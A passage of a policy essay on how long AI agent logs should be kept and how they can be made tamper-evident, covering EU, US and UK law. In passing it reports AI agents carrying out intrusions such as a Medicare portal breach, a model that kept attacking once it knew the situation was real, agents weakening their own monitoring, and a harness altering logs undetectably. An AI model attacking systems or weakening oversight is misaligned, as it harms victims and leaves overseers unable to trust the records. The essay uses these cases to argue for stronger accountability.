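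The cause of a failure can be hard to find even in a complete log. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. None of the studies of AI trading agents that they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence and prefer outside records, such as a broker's statement of what the agent bought. The Philadelphia police's copy of the tip is an outside record of this kind. Agents have also weakened their own monitoring, so logs must be written where the agent cannot change them.

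Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete inputs and outputs by default, but they accept that this costs money and exposes private information. They therefore suggest keeping everything for an initial period, such as Anthropic's 30-day default, and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Logs could be kept longer from the start where agents do riskier work, such as giving financial advice or making purchases through a user's account. The researchers concede that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention, and suggest limiting which customers can have it.

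### Thirty days is too short

The initial retention period has to last until someone notices that something went wrong. In three of the four incidents below, noticing could take well over 30 days.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Discovery | Time to discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Up to 54 days | September 24 |
| New South Wales website | June | September 29 | At least 91 days | October 2 |
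| Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | Up to 81 days | October 9 |
| AISI test | July 25–28 | July 28 | Up to 3 days | August 4 |

Under a 30-day rule, the Medicare log would have been deleted by July 19, more than three weeks before OpenAI documented the breach. OpenAI could reconstruct the breach because it had kept records of its own training and evaluation runs for longer. If a customer's agent had done the same thing through the API, OpenAI's ordinary abuse-monitoring log would probably have been deleted by then. Investigators would have depended on whatever the customer or the website had chosen to keep.

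Even 90 days would have been too short for the New South Wales incident. Six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for some logs, would have covered all four incidents. These delays probably understate the problem, because a company searching its logs can find only incidents whose logs still exist. OpenAI was still searching backwards through its logs month by month in October, and it warned that it might contact more organisations, according to 凤凰网's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026), a Chinese news report.

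This exposes a weakness in the proposal to extend retention once an investigation is needed, because the log may already have been deleted by the time anyone learns of the incident. The proposal to keep riskier agents' logs longer from the start is better, and open internet access seems a sensible reason to do so. The privacy risk is probably low for a company's own test runs, which should contain little confidential customer information. It is higher for a customer's agent that reads emails or medical files. In that case, it might be reasonable to keep the commands the agent sent to outside systems for longer than the private documents it read.

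Searching records can cost much more than storing them. Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. If storage cost two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that data would cost about $1 million a month, compared with more than $15 million for the search. OpenAI uses AI for the search because it estimates that a person reading without sleep would need about 66 million years. Records of the Medicare breach existed throughout June and July, but they were of no use until OpenAI looked for the breach. Regular searches would let companies find incidents sooner and might allow shorter retention periods.

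### Replaying an incident

Investigators can test what an agent would have done under different conditions by rerunning the same model on the recorded inputs with one detail changed. Anthropic did this in its September review of the incidents in which Claude had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This result, which the original log alone could not have provided, undermines the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake.

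Such a test requires the same model. If Mythos 5 had been unavailable and investigators had used a newer model that attacked less often, they would have underestimated how likely the original attack was.

Companies withdraw models quickly. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines 22 models withdrawn by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and the longest was 40. The paper also compares how an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a replacement that its hosting company recommended decided the same 50 test cases. The replacement reversed 19 decisions, or 38% (95% confidence interval 26% to 52%), and in 18 of these it declined something the older model had approved. The two models ran with different settings, which may account for some of the difference. Still, nobody could safely use the replacement to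 work out why the older model had made a particular decision.

An investigator needs to know the exact model version, because a provider can update the model behind a product name. The record should also name the settings and the hosting service, since services can withdraw the same model at different times. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date. To replay the interaction, an investigator also needs the original responses from websites and tools, because a website that has since been repaired would respond differently.

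Even the right model may not produce the same output twice. Ku and Siddiqui report an experiment in which each case was run three times on each of four models. The decision varied in only 2% of the combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40% for one pair of models and 24% for the other. Investigators should therefore run a replay several times and not treat the reasons it produces as the reasons for the original decision.

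A provider that withdraws a model from customers could keep a private copy and let investigators test it under supervision, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for severe incidents. This would expose far fewer people than keeping millions of conversations, though someone would have to pay to keep the old software running. By the time of the benefits tribunal in 2034, the model would be eight years old. With a complete log, the tribunal could see that the agent had used another woman's earnings. It would also need the model to test whether the agent would have approved the claim with the correct earnings.

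## What the EU AI Act and US state laws require to be kept

OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate their agents' conduct because they had chosen to keep the logs. The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the minimum retention period for logs is just six months. New laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and require safety plans, incident reports or audits from developers.

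### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as a medical device or a lift, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking students' work, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims or deciding who gets public benefits. The benefits office's agent would fall under the last of these uses.

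A listed system is exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. Having a person make the final decision isn't enough to exempt a system. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences that decision.

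Most chatbot conversations fall outside the rules because a system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, marketing and technical documents. People who use AI for purely personal purposes also have no duties as deployers. The rules would therefore normally cover the office's handling of the claimant's claim but not her evening conversation about her illness, which is roughly where the line should be.

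The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising invites those uses. This would close a loophole, but it might also extend the logging duties to a general chatbot's private conversations. The final guidelines should rule that out. The Act already has a narrower remedy, since an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening CVs can become subject to the provider's duties.

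The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a security service like the Stasi could use AI for these purposes without any duty under the Act to keep logs. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### Four duties to keep records

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, includes the four articles that matter most here.

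| Article | Who has the duty | What the Act requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management files and the declaration that the system meets EU rules | 10 years from the system's release |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under the provider's control | 6 months |
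| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under the deployer's control | 6 months |

Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging, but mostly doesn't specify what the log must contain. The log must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, with a level of detail "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A provider of a benefits or hiring system might argue that times and error codes are enough, but such a log would omit most of the nine kinds of record that the benefits tribunal could use.

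The ten years in Article 18 run from the system's release rather than from the decision in dispute. If a vendor released a system in 2028 and an employer used it to reject a job applicant in 2037, the duty to keep the documentation could end in 2038. The Act requires EU countries to plan for keeping this documentation if the provider goes bankrupt, but it makes no similar provision for logs.

National authorities can demand the logs from a provider, and a company that breaks its record-keeping duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a government could exempt its benefits offices from the main penalty for losing records that could be used as evidence against them.

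### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. The exemption may not last long for systems built on commercial AI models, because providers often retire an AI model within two years and replacing it would probably count as a significant change.

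Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the system has not changed. The Omnibus did not change this date. An EU benefits office using an unchanged system from 2026 could therefore go four years without a duty under the Act to keep logs.

### A rejected applicant sues after nine months

Suppose a vendor releases a hiring system in January 2028, after the rules take effect. On March 1, an employer uses it to rank applicants and rejects a woman the system ranked near the bottom. She later hears that other women with similar experience were also rejected, and on December 1 she sues for discrimination. Until then, neither company has reason to expect a claim.

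| Record | Position on December 1, 2028 |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the system's design, version and test results | Must exist until January 2038 |
| Quality-management files and declaration of conformity | Must exist until January 2038 |
| The vendor's and employer's automatic logs of her application | May be gone since September 1 |
| A model supplier's copy of the text it processed | May be gone since about March 31, under the usual 30-day API default |
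| The AI model that ranked her | The Act does not require anyone to keep it running |
| Her CV and the recruiter's notes | The Act sets no period for these as such; other laws may |

The model supplier appears in the table because many hiring systems rely on another company's AI. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues examined such a system with a bank's developers and compliance staff. The system extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter then decides. If the extraction step missed the woman's degree, she could be rejected even if every later step worked perfectly. The company that assembles the system is responsible for complying with the Act, but Punzi and colleagues warn that it may struggle to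 get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier.

The surviving documentation could show that the system scored women lower in tests, but not what happened to this woman's application. Ku and Siddiqui note that neither Article 18 nor Article 19 guarantees that the original model will still be available, so it might not be possible to rerun her application.

She also has no direct right under these articles to see the documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. An equality body could request it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That regulator can obtain documents from the vendor or employer if necessary. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. If she had asked for one in the spring, she might have had a written account of the decision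 before the log disappeared.

There is a good argument that the employer should have kept the log for longer. Six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Since rejected applicants predictably sue, the period for a hiring system should be at least as long as the time they have to do so. Germany generally gives them two months to complain to the employer and three more to go to court, whereas France allows five years for a discrimination claim. But the Act doesn't mention time limits for suing, and a cautious vendor may prefer six months, the only figure it gives.

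Deleting the log could also hurt the employer. Under EU discrimination law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. If the test results or the pattern of rejections were enough to shift that burden, the employer would need the missing log to defend itself.

### The pull towards deletion

European data protection law discourages companies from keeping the log just in case. Under the GDPR, an organisation must have a specific purpose for holding personal data, collect no more than that purpose needs and delete the data when the purpose ends. The AI Act leaves these rules unchanged, and its six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A company therefore has a clear duty to keep the log for six months but must justify keeping it any longer. In practice, companies could easily end up deleting logs as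 soon as the six months are over. The chatbot bills before US legislators set explicit maximums but no minimum.

An employer could rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims to keep the log until the deadline for suing had passed, with access limited to those handling a dispute. It would be harder to justify keeping every applicant's log for ten years because one of them might sue. One practitioner read the law differently, telling Chappidi and colleagues that the GDPR and other rules "require endless retention of business activity records". The GDPR requires organisations to document how they process personal data, but that doesn't oblige them to keep the data for ever.

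Data protection law can also help the applicant. She can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, and the employer must normally reply within a month. If she suspects something early enough to ask while the log still exists, she can get at least the parts about her.

### Three US state laws

The state laws apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, not to the employers and public offices that use them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the developers' main duties.

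| Law | Starts | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

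None of these duties requires a developer to keep interaction logs. California comes closest to a retention rule by requiring developers to keep, for five years, any information they redact from published safety documents. This preserves information about a system, but not records of what it did to anyone.

Reporting and auditing both depend on logs. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't discovered, and OpenAI took weeks or months to discover some of its agents' intrusions. An auditor in Illinois may ask for the records behind a company's safety claims but can read only those that still exist. A state that requires reports within 72 hours should also set a minimum period for keeping the activity logs needed to write them.

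### Records that nobody can quietly change

US law is much stricter about broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep core financial records for six years and many others, including messages about their business, for three. A firm can store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase or, since 2023, in a system that records every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can reconstruct the original. The AI Act's articles on logs don't include a comparable safeguard against alteration.

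These rules suit AI agents less well than human traders. Ren and colleagues explain that order records still show what an agent bought or sold and when, but no longer show why. Older rules relied on three assumptions that may all fail for an AI agent: the firm had written down a trading program's logic, the firm's official books held all the information that mattered, and the same program would respond to the same data in the same way.

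In an invented example, an agent reads a doctored headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, stores the belief that the company's prospects are good, and buys shares two days later and again two days after that. The order records would correctly show both purchases, but to find the cause, an investigator would also need the headline as the agent received it and a history of the agent's memory. US banking regulators replaced their guidance on checking financial models in April 2026, but the new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents.

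The broker-dealer rules are still a useful precedent because they show that an industry can keep unalterable records for years. They are a weaker model for consumer chatbots because a broker's business messages mostly record the conduct of a regulated firm. The rules have also pushed some business conversations onto employees' personal phones and apps such as WhatsApp, where the firm kept no copy. US regulators have fined many financial firms for this since 2021.

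### How record-keeping changes what people record

The October 2025 study by Chappidi and colleagues suggests that such evasion is not confined to finance. They adapted the computer scientist Philip Agre's 1993 account of how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In what they call "accountability capture", an organisation reshapes its work and systems to produce the records that accountability requires, and people adjust their behaviour in turn. For example, some office workers whose employers track attendance swipe their cards, have a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

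The researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, an online panel. They screened them for experience using or managing algorithmic systems until they had 100 respondents from 21 countries. The survey combined multiple-choice questions with optional written answers.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
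| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Their organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Their organisation keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |

Of the 58 respondents who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, and some said staff had become more careful about documenting their work. Others described colleagues who became less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In the most worrying case, employees altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

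The survey is evidence that these reactions occur, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how common they are in organisations generally. The respondents came from an online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were reporting what they had noticed about colleagues. People who falsify records also try not to be noticed.

An SEC-style audit trail would have exposed the employees who changed data for the audit, because it would have kept both the alteration and the reversal. It would be less useful against records that are misleading from the start. If the benefits office began to check how long caseworkers spent on each refusal, a caseworker could open the file and wait five minutes before clicking. If the office required a written reason, she could paste the same sentence into forty cases. She would have more incentive to do both if managers also used the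 log to rank staff.

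## Governments' own use of AI under public-records law

Officials at a government benefits office may decide whether to keep AI logs that record their own conduct. Public-records laws limit that control by requiring public bodies to document their work, forbidding them to destroy the documents without permission, and letting outsiders ask to see them.

A government's records of its own AI use are the AI records most like a police archive, because they can show what the state did to particular people, as the patrol chart and medal list did in Guatemala.

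### Four uses and their logs

Some US police forces use Axon's Draft One software to draft reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the software did not keep its original draft. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Without that draft, a defence lawyer can't tell whether a false statement in a report came from the officer or the software. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report.

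Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. Documents that the charity Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials can accept a recommendation with a click but must explain why they reject one. The log therefore contains no reasons for the decisions in which an official may simply have obeyed the software.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. An internal assessment, released in 2024 under freedom-of-information law, found that the system flagged people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The assessment is useful evidence about the system, but it would not show a claimant why the software had flagged her.

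Outsiders know least about military logs. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing, and that they spent about 20 seconds checking each name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists, but it has published no logs that would let outsiders check. In guidance from August 2025, the U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its AI systems to capture the records those systems generate, including prompts. It also warned that people could use the same tools to evade freedom-of-information rules "on a large scale". There is no public information on how far its units follow the guidance.

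### When a prompt becomes a record

Under the US Federal Records Act, material is a record if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and kept it, or should keep it, for its value as evidence or information. Staff can delete other material at will, but they may destroy a record only under a schedule, approved by the National Archives, that sets how long to keep each kind of record.

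The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained in August 2026 how this works for AI. Using a chatbot does not by itself create a record (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Whether the material becomes a record depends on what staff do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. If the benefits office in the earlier example were a US federal agency, the guidance would probably apply as follows.

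| Material | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The claimant's application and the refusal letter | Records, which the office must keep for as long as the schedule for claim files requires |
| The agent's draft refusal, saved in the office's system | A record, but perhaps one that staff can destroy once the letter exists |
| The office's system prompt | A record, because the office used it to decide claims |
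| Tool calls and reasoning text left on the supplier's servers | Not necessarily records until the office captures and uses them |
| A clerk's question about her own pregnancy leave | Not a record |
| The commercial AI model | Not a record unless the office substantially modified it |

The draft refusal is the most worrying case. The guidance describes an "intermediary" record as one that staff use in creating a later record, and lets them destroy it once the later one exists. Read literally, this could cover the agent's draft, its notes and its search results. The schedule behind the guidance excludes anything needed as evidence of decision-making, but the guidance omits that limit. An official who read only the guidance could in good faith delete much of what the tribunal would need.

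The emphasis on reliance leaves another gap. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether a planned cut in benefits is lawful. It answers that the cut is probably unlawful, and she goes ahead anyway. If she didn't save the answer or show it to anyone, it is probably not a record, because the guidance excludes results that the agency never acts on. Yet the exchange would be good evidence that she had reason to doubt the plan.

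Audit trails, the logs of what each employee asked and received, raise a similar problem. If an agency captures a trail to investigate an employee, the trail becomes a record. If the agency never investigates, the trail may not be a record, in which case nothing in the Act would stop staff from deleting it. The trail is therefore less likely to survive when no employee is under investigation, even if a member of the public has reason to suspect the agency.

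The National Archives approves the schedules, but each agency first decides whether material counts as a record. South African security officials exploited the same kind of discretion when they treated sensitive files as if they were not archives. The American guidance is far more specific than the South African law was. Agencies can ask the National Archives for advice but don't have to.

### Indiana's broader rule

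State rules can reach further. According to the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Records Management & Artificial Intelligence*, anything an official does with AI for work is a public record, even on a personal account. State policy forbids officials to use personal AI accounts for work, but the records law still applies to those who do. For example, a police chief who asked a consumer chatbot to word an unlawful order would be creating a public record.

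Indiana's archivists also say that the more an office relies on an AI system to make decisions, the more it should keep of the prompts, source data, tests and decision criteria. For the benefits agent, this would preserve much of what the tribunal needs. A chat used for brainstorming might be worth keeping only briefly. The archivists call keeping everything "a strategy for chaos", and they set no standard retention period, so an office has to work one out from the subject and purpose of each exchange.

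Staff may have to save these chats by hand. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records. An official who wants a conversation to disappear might only need to wait for the supplier to delete it.

### A minister's ChatGPT history

British freedom-of-information law covers any recorded information that a public authority holds, so a prompt does not have to pass the American test of what is worth preserving. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. According to this guidance, the public can request both the prompts that staff write for work and the AI's answers. If the tool stores old conversations, the authority must search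 them. Staff should also move official material into the authority's own records system and give it a retention period. Being wrong does not exempt an answer from disclosure, and a wrong answer may explain a bad decision.

The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026) makes clear that the guidance did not change the law. A requester had already tested that law in January 2025 by asking for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused the request in its *Response* (2025). The export would have mixed official and personal conversations, and the department estimated that converting one of the files and separating the conversations would exceed the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours' work.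 But it offered to supply a plain-text copy of the official conversations if someone asked for that instead.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received a request in those words the same day and released the conversations in March 2025. Kyle had asked ChatGPT which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and how to explain antimatter. He had also asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT's ten reasons included a lack of government support.

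Separating official chats from personal ones protected Kyle's privacy and still let the public see how he used ChatGPT at work. But outsiders had to trust the department to sort them correctly. The released text also had no dates, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT's answer on small businesses came before or after any decision Kyle made about them. Such metadata was in the file that the department had found too expensive to convert.

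Three days after the release, someone requested the official AI prompts of four other ministers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In April the department refused, calling the request "vexatious", a legal category that includes requests whose burden far outweighs their value. In explaining the refusal, it mentioned a large volume of material "unrelated to the issue" of Kyle's ChatGPT history and suggested narrowing the request to, for example, an email with a particular subject line. The requester had not asked about Kyle or emails, so some of the wording may have come from the answer to a different request.

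Two cities in Washington State, Everett and Bellingham, have released far more. In 2025 the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT conversations. The broadcasters reported that a Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would keep a particular company from winning. The finished requirements might have looked innocent, so the prompt was better evidence of their purpose than the official document.

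### Who owns a president's records

Kyle's chats were available partly because he had not deleted them. In the United States, courts are considering whether Congress can require a president to keep official records.

For about 200 years, presidents decided what to do with their papers. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made official records public property. It covers electronic records but not purely private material. While in office, the president controls the records and may destroy those without lasting value, but only after getting the written views of the Archivist, the head of the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested in the records, he or she must notify it, and the president must wait 60 days before destroying them. When a president leaves office, the records go to the National Archives, and the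 public can generally request them after five years. The president can restrict access to some kinds, such as confidential advice, for up to twelve years.

On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Act was unconstitutional. It argued that Congress had no power to regulate a president's papers and that doing so violated the separation of powers. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar law on President Nixon's tapes and papers, but the Office said that law was narrower and responded to an extraordinary scandal. It also argued that the Court had understated the burden on the presidency. The Office advised that President Trump "need not further comply", a line that American Oversight, a watchdog group, quoted when it went to court.

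The next day, the White House gave its staff new rules. Staff still had to preserve most paper and electronic records, but could discard a text message unless it was the only record of a decision or contained information not available elsewhere. Historians, press-freedom campaigners and watchdog groups sued.

On May 20, 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in their favour in *American Historical Association v. Trump*. He found that the Act was probably constitutional, since Congress can make records created in office federal property and regulate them. The government had given no evidence of what compliance cost, and every president since 1978 had complied, including Trump in his first term.

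Bates also identified three kinds of record that the new White House rules put at risk:

- Staff had no instruction to preserve work messages on personal phones. Texts from work phones went into an archive automatically.
- The rules did not cover records that the president or vice president created themselves.
- They did not require anyone to consult the Archivist before destroying records, and the government's lawyer could not promise that the president would.

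The government also argues that advisers will be less candid if the public may one day read what they wrote. Chatbots could make this worse, because people type half-formed thoughts into them that they would never put in a memo. But the Act already allows years of secrecy, and a president can go to court to keep privileged material closed for longer. Records that are closed rather than destroyed also remain available to later governments. John Bellinger, who worked for President George W. Bush's National Security Council, told NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that the staff sometimes asked for Clinton-era papers to learn what foreign leaders had said. Michael Edney, another former Bush official, thinks the current Act goes too far on access and disclosure but that Congress could probably pass a valid preservation law. Preserving records but keeping them closed for years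 seems a better way to protect candour than letting a president destroy them.

Bates ordered White House offices and staff to follow the Act. The administration said it was complying, Foretek (2026) reported on May 29 in *White House Says It's Following Presidential Records Law*. The administration appealed on June 2, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. Its only argument on appeal is that the entire Act is unconstitutional, the American Historical Association says. Three appeals judges heard the case on October 16 and pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a president's authority over the records, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court had not ruled by early December, and the case may go to the Supreme Court.

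### When officials control their own records

Even if the Act survives, it protects AI chats poorly. Staff who use a private messaging account for official business must copy the message to an official account within 20 days. But the rule defines electronic messages as communication "between individuals", so it probably does not cover a conversation with a chatbot. The general duty to preserve official records would still apply, though nobody else would have a copy that could reveal a breach.

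The same problem limits the court's order. Bates did not apply it to the president or vice president, because courts generally can't tell a president how to perform official duties. He reasoned that their aides would have to preserve whatever the two men sent them. That covers messages to aides, but if a president drafts an order with a chatbot on his own phone, the conversation goes only to the company that runs the chatbot.

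The Archivist is also a weak check. The president can dismiss the Archivist, as Trump did with Colleen Shogan in February 2025, and courts can't review a president's judgment that a record has no value. The best protection for the White House texts between the Archivist's advice and a lawsuit was a system that had already copied them. But whether the system saved a message depended on which phone staff used, and officials may deliberately send the most damaging messages from a phone it doesn't cover.

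The historians could sue in time because the White House had put its new rules in writing. They could not request the records for at least eight years, but Bates accepted that they were already at risk of harm because deleted messages cannot be recovered. If officials had quietly let their chats expire, the historians might have had nothing to challenge until the records were gone.

### Logs that contractors hold

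Many public bodies use AI that a private company runs, so the fullest log may be on the company's servers. US law is unclear on whether that log is a government record. Under the National Archives' guidance, an agency's records include those that contractors create on its behalf. But an agency has not necessarily "received" a conversation that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude merely stores. A contractor that builds and runs the benefits agent would probably be creating federal records, whereas a company that only supplies the underlying model might not be, even if its log is the only complete one.

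British law allowed for a different result in the Kyle case because it covers information that someone else holds on an authority's behalf. The department applied that rule to his official chats. Indiana takes a similar position on personal accounts. Both approaches depend on what the official was doing, which is a better test than who owns the server where the words are stored.

Even where the government has a right to the log, the contractor may already have deleted it or, under zero data retention, never have stored it. An agency could solve this by requiring the contractor to deliver the complete log in a usable format, both regularly and when the contract ends. A right to copies on request is less useful, because the agency may not ask until after the contractor has deleted the log. But an agency that would rather not have the evidence could leave these terms out of the contract.

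The US Freedom of Information Act expressly covers material that a contractor keeps for an agency's records management, but a company may argue that it keeps its logs for its own purposes, such as detecting abuse. The company may also ask the agency to withhold system prompts or scores as confidential business information. That exemption can protect a real trade secret, but an instruction for an agent to refuse doubtful claims is a rule of public administration, even if the company wrote it. Sometimes the agency could release the instruction and withhold the software around it.

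### Security and intelligence work

US agencies can withhold properly classified information, and police can withhold details of investigative techniques if releasing them would help people evade the law. In Britain, the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are outside the Freedom of Information Act, and other public bodies can't be made to release information that came from them. The EU's logging duty doesn't apply to systems used only for national security.

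Some of this secrecy is justified, because a log of an intelligence search could identify an informant or show a target how to avoid detection. But the same log could show that an agency had watched a journalist or given its AI system a false premise. Secrecy also slows requests for less sensitive files, because staff have to find and remove anything exempt. Jason Baron, a former director of litigation at the US National Archives, says in Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last* that complete answers can take years, or occasionally more than a decade. An AI log kept for six months would usually be gone by then, unless the request led the agency to save it.

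US intelligence agencies must preserve federal records even when those records are exempt from disclosure, but outsiders may not discover a breach until long afterwards. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations of terrorism suspects, some of whom it had tortured. The public learned of this two years later, and in 2010 a special prosecutor decided not to charge anyone for destroying the tapes. The agency's inspector general had reviewed them in 2003, but the CIA still held them, and its officers could destroy them without the agreement of anyone outside the agency.

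## Technical ways to keep records checkable but closed

A copy of the CIA's interrogation tapes held outside the agency would have protected the evidence, but it would also have let another institution watch them. Cryptography can reduce this conflict. An outsider can hold a short code that makes any change to a record detectable without revealing its contents, or an encrypted copy that the outsider cannot open alone.

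### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log lets others detect any later change or deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If an official alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The official could hide this by recalculating every later hash, so someone else must hold a recent hash for comparison. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a 2026 paper on evidence from AI agents, makes the same point about any log that stays entirely under its operator's control. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and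 Stornetta, who wanted to prove when a digital document had existed. In the 1990s their company began printing a hash in the New York Times every week so that nobody could change it unnoticed.

A Merkle tree lets someone check one record without seeing the others. Suppose a benefits agency has a batch of 1,048,576 claim records.

1. Software calculates the hash of each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. It repeats this until, after 20 rounds, one hash remains, called the root.
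3. The agency sends the root to outsiders, such as a court and a newspaper.
4. To prove years later that a record was in the batch, the agency produces the record and 20 other hashes, one from each round. The tribunal hashes the record, combines the result with each of the 20 in turn, and checks that it arrives at the root.

A proof made up of twenty 32-byte hashes takes 640 bytes, and doubling the batch would add only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Web browsers already rely on hash trees like these to check the certificates that identify websites.

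The agency could print those 640 bytes as a square barcode on the claimant's refusal letter. If the agency produced an altered file in 2034, the file would not match the barcode. If the agency produced nothing, the letter would still show that a record had existed, which South Africa's investigators often could not establish. The software should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the text of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

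### What a verified log can leave out

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the software logged it, but not that the record was true or that the software logged everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check.

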